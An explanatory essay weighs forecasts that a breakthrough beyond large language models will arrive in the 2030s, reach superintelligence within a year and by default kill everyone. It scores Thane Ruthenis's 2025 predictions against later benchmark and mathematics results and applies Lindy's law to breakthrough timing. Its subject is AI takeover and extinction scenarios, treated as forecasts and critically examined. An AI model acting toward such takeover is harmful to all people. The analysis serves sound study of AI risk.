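# Forecasts of an AI breakthrough beyond large language models, and the claim that it would soon kill everyone

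## What is being forecast: a breakthrough, a takeoff and a catastrophe

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few forecasters think that LLMs will never reach general intelligence, that somebody will find a different kind of AI that does, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone will be dead within a year of the discovery. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, combines these claims. Steven Byrnes, who studies the human brain as a guide to what future AI may be like, argues for a similar picture at much greater length in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

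The combination is unusual. People who doubt LLMs often treat the doubt as a reason to stop worrying about AI. Scott Alexander argues against that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). People who do worry about AI mostly have LLMs in mind. Byrnes guesses that over 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

### How developers make an LLM, and what doubters find missing

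An LLM is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple connected units, with an adjustable strength (a "weight") on each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in building one. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, largely text from the internet. The network predicts what comes next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has learned a broad range of information and patterns but is not yet a useful assistant.

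Post-training turns it into one. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes comes from human judgements and, for mathematics and code, can come from an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning is also used to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can also turn the model into an AI agent by adding software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

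A statement about what "LLMs" cannot do could therefore refer to the pretrained network alone or to the whole system built around it. Byrnes uses the broader sense, counting image and sound capabilities, post-training and tool use as parts of an LLM, and still expects it to fall short. Ruthenis likewise predicts that reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond tasks with easily checked answers. The broader sense makes their claim bolder, because it would count against them if an LLM with good tools and a great deal of extra training reached general intelligence.

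One thing they think is missing is lasting learning. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The model can use whatever fits in its context window (the material it can take in at one time), but none of it changes the weights. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to having amnesia. They argue that very long context windows hide the problem but fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest a fairly modest remedy, an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

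Doubters also point to long, unfamiliar tasks. Ruthenis argues that LLMs rely on a large set of memorised templates and lose track of a problem when describing it requires a complicated combination of them. Byrnes's proposed test is to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experts agreed that AI could not carry out multi-day projects on its own or solve mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. That assessment rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover later systems.

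The remaining gap is novel insight, which is also the hardest to measure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, described in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915.

But Hassabis only partly supports the doubters' case. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. By October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, partly because of progress with agents, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Someone can accept nearly all the gaps on the list and still think that ordinary research will close them soon. The doubters' argument also requires that ordinary work on LLMs cannot close them.

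### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work without human help. Writers define it more precisely in different ways. For Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they deliberately exclude economic value from the definition. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Byrnes means a system that can conceive and carry out an ambitious project, as people and groups of people do. A system might pass the psychological tests of Hendrycks and colleagues and still, like nearly every well-educated adult, be unable to build a billion-dollar company. Forecasters who give different dates for AGI may therefore be predicting different systems.

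Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all fields. Byrnes emphasizes this ability over existing knowledge. A superintelligence that had never come across cryptocurrency might be unable to answer a question about it, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand the subject better than the world's experts.

Takeoff is the rise from some stated level of AI capability to superintelligence. A common account of how it could happen quickly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. In *What comes after AGI?*, Tim Genewein (2026) of Google DeepMind lists this as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models and more data, shifts in the underlying technology, and better coordination among agents. Ruthenis and Byrnes do not expect LLMs to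 reach AGI before the breakthrough, but Genewein's list allows for that order, and the LLMs might then help bring the breakthrough about.

### How large a change counts as a breakthrough

A breakthrough beyond LLMs is a new method that does what LLMs supposedly cannot. Ruthenis allows for anything from a slight change to the LLM's architecture to a wholly new "neurosymbolic" approach, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. Byrnes expects something more radical, a learning algorithm that works on the same principles as the human brain and gains its abilities without imitating human text.

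Alexander illustrates the range with a family tree of AI. Neural networks appear in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's LLMs) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Views differ on how far back the last common ancestor of LLMs and AGI lies. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a critic of LLMs, thinks the first AGI may belong to the deep-learning branch but not to the LLM branch within it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning to supply only some of the ideas. Byrnes's algorithm would branch off earlier than a successor to the transformer would.

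The term is broad enough to cover both a slight change of architecture and a wholly new learning algorithm, which support different parts of the forecast. If a slight change is enough, it is easy to believe that LLMs "as they are" will fall short and that a breakthrough will follow, because researchers change architectures all the time. A reader who replied to Ruthenis argued roughly that small improvements might add up to AGI, and that people might afterwards call the result a new architecture. But small changes do not usually transform the world within a year. A wholly new learning algorithm makes the sudden jump more plausible, but it is also harder to find, and its arrival is harder to date. An argument that relies on a slight change to predict the breakthrough and on a new algorithm to predict the sudden jump would be using the term in two senses, even if nobody intended it.

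A big change in design also doesn't guarantee a big change in performance. Another reader of *A Bear Case* observed that cars did not descend from horses, yet the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. Ruthenis replied that he had been talking about design in that exchange, and that a leap in capability was a separate question. The two questions are separate, but his forecast requires both a big change in design and a leap in capability.

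### Four links and their product

The compound claim breaks into four links:

1. LLMs fall short of AGI.
2. The breakthrough that does reach AGI comes in the 2030s.
3. Takeoff then lasts less than a year.
4. Everyone dies.

The probability of the whole is a product, in which each factor assumes that the links before it hold (the vertical bar means "given that"):

P(1 and 2 and 3 and 4) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

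If the four probabilities were 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product would be 0.08, or 8%. These numbers are invented, not estimates. Someone could therefore find every link at least fairly plausible and still think the full story unlikely. The table changes one number at a time and keeps the other three fixed.

| Link changed | Old value | New value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs fall short | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
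| Breakthrough in the 2030s | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Takeoff under a year | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Everyone dies | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

On these numbers, going from 0.8 to complete certainty that LLMs will fail only raises the total from 8% to 10%. Most of the public argument concerns that link, but changing the estimates for takeoff speed and the chance of survival affects the total much more. Replies to *A Bear Case* divided along the same lines. Several readers gave its rough overall picture a probability of 60% to 80%, while one who agreed closely with Ruthenis about LLMs thought that his final conclusions did not follow from what came before.

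Each factor has to be conditional on the earlier links. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% across all futures should not use 0.2 for the fourth link, because that link covers only futures in which a new kind of AI has gone to superintelligence in under a year, and most people would judge those more dangerous than average. The words "by default" in Ruthenis's forecast also complicate the fourth link. If they mean "unless people take steps to prevent it", the probability by default could be high while the actual probability is lower.

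The 8% is also only part of the chance that AI kills everyone, because it leaves out catastrophes caused by LLMs, slow takeoffs that end badly, and breakthroughs in 2029 or 2045. A forecaster could be wrong about when a breakthrough comes and still be right that it would kill everyone. If a breakthrough is certain to come eventually, and its date doesn't affect the later links, then dropping the date doubles the product to 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16.

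### When the clock starts

A forecast of "under a year" needs a starting point, such as the first paper that contains the key idea, the first result that impresses people outside the research area, or the day a system first performs at human level.

A breakthrough can come years before a successful product, as it did with LLMs. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT, which Alexander calls the first commercially successful product built on it, came out in 2022. A timeline that starts with the paper is therefore five years longer than one that starts with ChatGPT. Alexander thinks the next gap could be shorter, since most of those five years went into scaling up and the computing power now exists.

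The length of a takeoff depends on which event marks its start. Suppose a paper appears in January 2031, a system built on it does something startling in January 2034, another reaches human level that July, and superintelligence arrives in November 2034. The takeoff lasts three years and ten months measured from the paper, ten months from the startling result, or four months from human level. A forecast of "under a year" would be wrong if measured from the paper, but right if measured from either of the later events.

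Ruthenis counts his one year from when someone "will figure out" the new approach. If he means having the idea on paper, the engineering, the training, the takeoff and the deaths of eight billion people must all happen within a year, which is an extreme claim. If he means having a highly capable working system, the claim is much milder. His wording leaves unclear which he means. Byrnes defines his starting point more carefully. His estimate of zero to two years begins when the new method stops looking irrelevant to AGI, for instance because it helps with AI research, opens up a huge market or is visibly intelligent. He grants that reaching that point will take a lot of work, which he doesn't count towards the two years. The forecasts also end at different events, Byrnes's at superintelligence and Ruthenis's at extinction, so the two periods can't be compared directly.

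The choice of starting point changes the final probability. A person might give a takeoff of under a year a probability of 0.1 measured from the first paper, 0.4 from the first impressive result and 0.7 from human level. With the other three invented numbers held fixed, the product would be 2%, 8% or 14%. The forecast date also has to refer to the same event used as the starting point. If the breakthrough is the paper, it could already be in an archive, unread, and a system that startles everyone in 2034 would not make "the 2030s" correct.

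## Thane Ruthenis's 2025 forecast and its record so far

Thane Ruthenis works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. He posted *A Bear Case* on 5 March 2025, shortly after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and xAI's Grok 3. He thought these models were largely consistent with LLMs continuing to improve but mostly ceasing to get generally smarter. In a footnote, he admitted that GPT-4.5 had slightly exceeded his expectations.

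Ruthenis predicted that by the 2030s LLMs would be used throughout the economy, but only as tools. He expected a different approach to reach AGI and, by default, to kill everyone within a year. That approach, he thought, could come from a large laboratory or a new startup. He dated it "probably in 2030s" and guessed that the missing insights were 5 to 15 years away, or between 2030 and 2040.

He called all this a baseline and said he wasn't fully committed to it, but he also made the strong prediction that rival views would lose their plausibility by the end of 2025.

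### Why he thought LLMs would stall

A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but Ruthenis thought an LLM might do the first brilliantly and the second badly. In his view, LLMs are competent only at problems whose solutions appear in their training data and at very similar problems. He argued that they seem to generalise further than that because people have a poor grasp of what the training data contains.

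This is also why he expected LLMs to lose track of long projects. As a project goes on, it accumulates its own details and looks less like any pattern they have memorised. His examples were coding agents that break down once a codebase becomes complex, and game-playing agents that get stuck in loops and escape only by accident. A larger model has memorised more patterns and lasts longer before this happens, but he did not think any model would last long enough.

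Ruthenis did not expect reinforcement learning to help much beyond tasks with easily checked answers, and in the comments he extended this doubt to mathematics and programming, which most people regard as easy to check. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid or that a program passes a set of tests, but it cannot confirm that the theorem was worth proving or that the program does what its user wanted.

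He also argued from the lack of early success in turning LLMs into capable agents. When people first asked LLMs to reason step by step, benchmark scores rose almost at once, which suggested that some ability to reason was already there. Nobody had found a comparable trick for making them act as agents. A commenter replied that prompting is a weak test, because it had never produced really long chains of reasoning either. Reinforcement learning did, and afterwards about 1,000 worked examples were enough to bring them out in another model. The ability to act as an agent could be present but unused in the same way. This reply has some force, because it describes what had only just happened with reasoning.

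### His 80% confidence and the one-year claim

Ruthenis gave his overall forecast a probability of about 80%. The other 20% covered cases in which someone builds a system capable of takeoff out of LLMs, so the 80% mostly reflects his confidence that LLMs will fall short. He gave no separate probability for a breakthrough in the 2030s or for extinction within a year.

Ruthenis also did not argue for the one-year claim, which he made in a single sentence. One commenter called that sentence "extremely overconfident", especially after so much scepticism about AI, and was surprised that nobody else had brought it up. When the reader who had compared early cars with horses pressed him on takeoff speed, Ruthenis called the subject a "bottomless rabbit hole" and declined to discuss it.

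He was free to postpone that argument, but because he did, his record on LLMs, good or bad, provides almost no support for the claim about extinction.

### The predictions and how they stand

| Prediction in March 2025 | When it falls due | Standing on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each GPT model adds less than the one before | By 2029, for GPT-6 | Against him on benchmarks |
| Rival views lose their plausibility | End of 2025 | Wrong |
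| Agents lose track of long tasks | No date | Against him up to about two working days, unmeasured beyond that |
| Reinforcement learning does not carry over beyond easily checked tasks | No date | Mixed |
| No autonomous "10x" engineers | 2030s | Open |
| Models beat FrontierMath (a set of very hard problems) | End of 2025, "mostly" expected | Hardest tier fell in September 2026 |
| Nobody "solves" mathematics with LLMs | No date | In serious doubt |

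The prediction about rival views is the easiest to judge. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism about early AGI in 2025, then a sudden swing in early 2026, when many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Opinion moved the opposite way from what Ruthenis expected, though the experts may have been wrong to change their minds.

His prediction about the GPT series is hard to score because OpenAI can choose version numbers as it likes. He said that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that the pattern would continue through GPT-6. But he also expected OpenAI to use the GPT-5 name for something other than a much larger GPT-4. He imagined GPT-6 as a model with about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. One reader calculated that this would take about three million chips in a system costing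 $300 billion, and that 2030 was a more likely date than 2029. Ruthenis answered that he had meant effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms.

GPT-5 disappointed many people when it appeared in August 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, said that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, replied that GPT-5 was only a little better than OpenAI's previous model, o3, but very much better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had released only GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and several updates between GPT-4 and GPT-5. More frequent releases make each improvement look smaller, even if total progress is the same.

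A measure that ignores version numbers avoids this problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time. The score rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show steep diminishing returns. Ruthenis did allow for "meaningless benchmark jumps", so a rising index alone can't refute him, but it makes it more important to know whether the models can do more actual work.

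### Long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something close to the ability that Ruthenis said LLMs lacked. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
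| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last two come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so these measurements can't show whether progress held steady, slowed or accelerated after spring 2026.

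In the comments, Ruthenis had predicted that further training would give agents "ever-so-slightly longer horizons", that each extension would need steeply more computing power, and that no model would learn the general skill of staying on course. The sixteenfold rise in horizons over about 13 months was much larger than he predicted. He could still be right about computing power, since the length of the horizons doesn't show how much each gain required.

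He also objected to METR's tasks. After reading METR's own account of how they differ from real work, he concluded that the test environments were unrealistically clean, with little room for error and an easy path to the right answer. Another commenter, also sceptical of LLMs, distinguished two kinds of long job. A capable newcomer could take over the first kind halfway through by reading his predecessor's notes. The second kind depends on so much private knowledge that he would need months to learn how everything fits together. The commenter expected LLMs to master the first kind and to struggle with the second "now and forever". METR's tasks are mostly of the first kind, since a newcomer has to be able to start them without prior context. A commenter who worked at METR agreed that this kind of limitation was serious and said he would like to test models on new games and on freelance work.

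In September 2025 Ruthenis wrote under Zvi's post that LLMs might become transformative within the decade if METR's trend really held for tasks longer than a month. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly ten times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon. Anthropic estimates that horizons double about every four months. At that rate, models would reach a one-month horizon in 13 or 14 months, or by about May 2027. The threshold is not remote, though this extrapolation goes far beyond what METR can measure, and completing half the tidy tasks in a test suite is much less than doing a month of somebody's actual job.

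### Software engineers

Ruthenis expected that a senior programmer with AI models would do the work of a whole team. He did not expect an AI model to replace a junior programmer outright, which would require an AI that can carry a job from start to finish by itself. The distinction matters for judging this prediction because either change would reduce the demand for juniors.

For most of 2025, the evidence favored Ruthenis's side of this argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in the same month as Ruthenis's post that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months. Six months later, Zvi estimated that AI wrote about 40% of code generated and 20% to 25% of code that went into production.

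Programmers reported a marked improvement in AI coding late in the year. *November Inflection* (2026), on the software site martinfowler.com, says that many harder coding problems suddenly came within reach with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A programmer with almost 40 years' experience writes there that he has not written a line of code by hand since late 2025. The programmer Simon Willison has collected similar reports on his blog. Max Woolf, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), had been trying to make the newest models fail by giving them tasks that would take him months, but they kept doing them correctly. Another developer quoted there thought, with a number of caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

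These are enthusiasts describing their own work, and in each case an experienced person chose the task and judged the result. This fits Ruthenis's prediction of a senior programmer with a team of AI models, though the team is far more capable than he led his readers to expect. He had said that software agents would run into trouble when a project became complex, but a job that takes a skilled developer months is complex by most standards. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, but people still supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Ruthenis's prediction that there will be no autonomous engineers runs to the 2030s, so it is still open, but AI is much closer to producing them than it was in March 2025.

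### Skill beyond the training environments

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes an argument close to Ruthenis's in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He observes that an industry now builds environments in which AI models practice using a web browser or making financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to practice with every program they might use. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The laboratories' spending suggests that they expect to need this training for some time, although they may just want something to sell in the meantime.

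ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a model can cope without such rehearsal. The player enters a small game-like environment without instructions and has to discover the rules by acting. People can solve every environment. According to the foundation's reports, the best model at release scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

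Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, but with a different harness, so the two scores don't show progress from 62.7% to 99.9%. A harness is the software that presents the environment to the model and manages its context window. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company, and the foundation uses that score for comparisons with other models. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

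Both scores count against Ruthenis's prediction that trained models would "reliably fall flat on their faces" in environments they had not practised in. The foundation does not publish the environments behind these scores, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation, though companies may well have trained on similar games. Ruthenis also argued that people kept building elaborate software around LLMs for almost no gain, which he took as strong evidence that LLMs had no real autonomy. But the gap between these two scores came from a change in the surrounding software, which removed nearly all of the remaining errors.

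But a computer can tell whether a player has won a game, whereas open-ended research has no such clear result. On open-ended research, the evidence favours Ruthenis. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors then assessed the two results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

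This almost exactly matches the division Ruthenis described, with competent work on the parts a computer can check and poor work where someone has to judge what is worth finding out. But the study covered only two cases, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. It also predates GPT-6 Astra. Repeating it on twenty papers, with judges who did not know whether a person or an AI had done the work, would be more useful than another benchmark.

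### What he said in September 2025

Six months after the post, Ruthenis wrote in a comment on Zvi's article that he was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever". He had made an effort to use the best models, o3 for mathematical research and Claude Opus 4.1 for coding, and had found them worse than he expected at understanding what they were doing. He granted that he might have been prompting them badly, but did not think this explained much. He still gave LLMs about a 20% chance of becoming transformative or killing everyone.

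To explain what he meant by saying that such a system would not be AGI, he described an enormous flowchart that lists a good response to every possible situation. With unlimited computing power, it would behave like a general intelligence, but nothing inside it would be reasoning. With less computing power, the flowchart has to shrink, and it quickly becomes a bad imitation. He compared LLMs to Cyc, a project that tried to reach AGI by having experts write down common knowledge as rules. It accumulated 30 million rules at a cost of $200 million. AI companies now pay experts to write examples instead, and he thought they were repeating the mistake on a larger scale. He believed a big enough LLM could kill everyone, but guessed that nobody would be able to afford one that big.

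On this account, "LLMs are not AGI" describes how LLMs work inside, so no test score could refute it. It is also no longer reassuring, because LLMs might still be able to do what AGI could do. The forecast assumes they can't, at least until the 2030s, and that assumption depends entirely on Ruthenis's guess about how much computing power a dangerous imitation would need. He based the guess on his reading of current trends and offered no calculation. He accepted that the two possibilities called for the same policy for most practical purposes.

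Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that recent results from the International Mathematical Olympiad made it impossible to rule out AGI from LLMs at about their current scale. He thought the main thing missing was continual learning, and that nobody knew how hard it would be to add because people had only begun to treat it as an important obstacle that year. Ruthenis published no revised forecast in the following months. As of late March 2026, his newest listed post was from 26 September 2025.

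### Mathematics and the escape clause

*A Bear Case* contains one explicit exception, which Ruthenis mentioned again later in the post. He thought that much longer chains of reasoning "may or may not lead to math being solved", and he expected that they would not. If they did, he wrote, he did not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Forecasters rarely name such a condition in advance, and AI has since moved a long way towards meeting it.

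In July 2025, AI still looked far from doing research mathematics. AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), warned against reading too much into the result. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the obstacles. The same month, Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, and the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems.

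By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). This score is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of the benchmark, with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

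Beating FrontierMath alone does not trigger the exception. Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat the benchmark by the end of 2025, calling it "not that difficult". Tier 4 did not exist when he wrote that, and models beat it about nine months after his date. He doubted that success on such problems would extend to real discoveries, and predicted that reports of AI innovation would keep turning out to be misleading or cherry-picked. In one of his examples, scientists had chosen a problem they already knew was ripe for solution, then picked the right hypothesis from the model's list.

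Several results from 2026 are hard to dismiss in that way. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had no commercial interest in the matter, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI and a group of physicists reported that certain interactions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, do not vanish in a special case where physicists had long assumed they did. GPT-5.2 had conjectured the formula for these interactions, and an internal OpenAI model had proved it. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a review by OpenAI's direct competitor Anthropic, called this a genuinely new result but left open how far the method would generalise.

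Then, around the end of July, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. This is a kind of cherry-picking, and it makes the success rate impossible to estimate, but the ten solutions are still real. OpenAI published versions of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

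On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, the one behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Mathematicians outside OpenAI have had almost no time to examine the manuscripts. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript's title, because a computer cannot do this.

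Ruthenis never defined "solved", and whether his exception now applies depends on what he meant. If he meant an AI that does a mathematician's whole job, including deciding which questions matter and inventing the concepts to approach them, nobody has shown that yet. Producing many proofs is compatible with his view that LLMs would be good at settling conjectures already stated precisely. But he also said in the comments that it would be a big deal if they could tackle the Millennium Prize Problems or problems that occupy a field for years, and that he was sceptical that it would scale so well. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions that include the Hodge conjecture and one about Navier–Stokes. If most of the October manuscripts survive checking, he was wrong to doubt that, and it would be hard to deny that the exception applies.

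That would end his support for the forecast, but it would not mean that he expected LLMs to reach AGI, since he said only that he could not estimate what would follow. It would also affect the date of the breakthrough. One reader had already suggested in March 2025 that solving mathematics might lead to much better AI algorithms. Ruthenis came close to the same idea in his *Research Agenda* (2025), a plan for making AI safe that he hoped to complete within a decade. He doubted that LLMs would progress quickly but gave "nontrivial weight" to the possibility. If they did, he wrote, AIs with superhuman ability in mathematics alone would probably arrive before any AI general enough to kill everyone, and they would cut years of mathematical research to almost nothing. He was thinking of his own safety research, but the same AIs would be available to anyone looking for a successor to the LLM, and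 the breakthrough could then come well before the 2030s.

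## Estimating when an unknown breakthrough will come

Ruthenis guessed that the missing insights were 5 to 15 years away, but *A Bear Case* gives no calculation for this. An answer in the comments explains the guess as a rough estimate of how many new ideas AGI seems to need and how big each one looks, and rules out a 50-year wait unless there is an international ban or a global catastrophe. One reader who agreed with most of the post couldn't see where the year 2030 came from and thought a wait of decades was plausible.

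No one can schedule an invention that hasn't been described yet, but a forecaster can look at how often inventions of that size have appeared in the past, or at whether an obstacle such as the cost of computing has recently gone away.

### Scott Alexander's estimate from past breakthroughs

Alexander uses the historical approach in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He grants the doubters that AGI needs a "new paradigm", his term for a breakthrough beyond LLMs, and asks how long one would take. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so he expects the next advance of that size in nine more years. The same reasoning applied to deep learning, which he dates to 2010, gives sixteen years.

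This rule of thumb has the name Lindy's law. It holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Here the thing that has lasted is the period without another advance as big as the transformer. Suppose that this period will turn out to be L years long, and that we have no reason to think we are near its beginning or its end. The fraction of it that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If *a* years have passed so far, the wait will exceed another *t* years only if L is greater than *a* + *t*. That is the same as saying that the fraction already passed, *a*/L, is smaller than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Since every fraction is equally likely,

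P(waiting more than *t* further years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

Setting this to one half gives *t* = *a*, so the median wait equals the time that has already gone by. There is a 25% chance that the breakthrough arrives within *a*/3 years, because the chance of a longer wait is *a*/(*a* + *a*/3), or three quarters. That comes to 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning, which matches Alexander's rounded figures of 3 and 5. He draws the fairly modest conclusion that even someone who insists on a new paradigm should allow a 25% chance of getting one in the next three to five years. People who expect LLMs to be enough think AGI will take about that long too.

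He doesn't mention the late end of the range. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 3*a*, which is 27 years for a transformer-sized advance and 48 years for one the size of deep learning. There is a 10% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 81 years.

### The share that falls in the 2030s

Ruthenis's forecast requires the chance for a particular decade, which Alexander does not work out. The 2030s begin about 3.6 years after May 2026 and end about 13.6 years after it. With *a* = 9, the chance that the breakthrough comes after the start of 2030 is 9/12.6, or 71%, and the chance that it comes after the start of 2040 is 9/22.6, or 40%. The difference, about 32%, is the chance that it comes in the 2030s.

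The table repeats the calculation for five landmarks from Alexander's list. Some rows here and below do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Last comparable breakthrough | Years elapsed | Before 2030 | In the 2030s | 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 29% | 32% | 40% |
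| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 6% | 13% | 81% |

The chance of a breakthrough before 2030 ranges from 6% to 64%, depending only on which past event the forecaster thinks the next one will resemble. Nearly every event in the table fits Ruthenis's broad definition of a breakthrough, while the learning algorithm that Byrnes expects is more like the events in the lower rows.

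Under this formula, the probability in the 2030s column peaks at 32%, when *a* is about 7. If the last comparable breakthrough was recent, the next one will probably come before 2030, and if it was long ago, the next one will probably come after 2040. Lindy's law therefore supports Alexander's claim that a breakthrough could come soon, but not Ruthenis's claim that one will "probably" come in the 2030s.

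The landmarks are also less clear-cut than their dates suggest. Readers of *A Bear Case* argued over whether the transformer was a single step. Attention, its central mechanism, had already made a big difference to machine translation in 2014, and the 2017 transformer paper combined several ideas. Counting from attention would move Alexander's median only from 2035 to 2038. But people pick landmarks after they know which papers mattered, and nobody would have known in 2014 to count from attention.

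### A steady rate, and more than one missing idea

Lindy's law is one of several reasonable models. Another treats breakthroughs as random events that arrive at a steady average rate. If one comes every *m* years on average, the chance of waiting more than *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), where e is about 2.718. With an average of nine years, this model gives a 45% chance that the next breakthrough will come in the 2030s.

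Both models start with a chance of about one in nine per year. The chance stays the same under the steady rate, but under Lindy's law it falls to about one in 13 by 2030 and one in 23 by 2040, because each year without a breakthrough is evidence that breakthroughs are rarer than people thought. Lindy's formula comes from assuming a steady rate of unknown value and averaging over a range of possible values. It therefore better reflects how little we can learn from a single nine-year gap.

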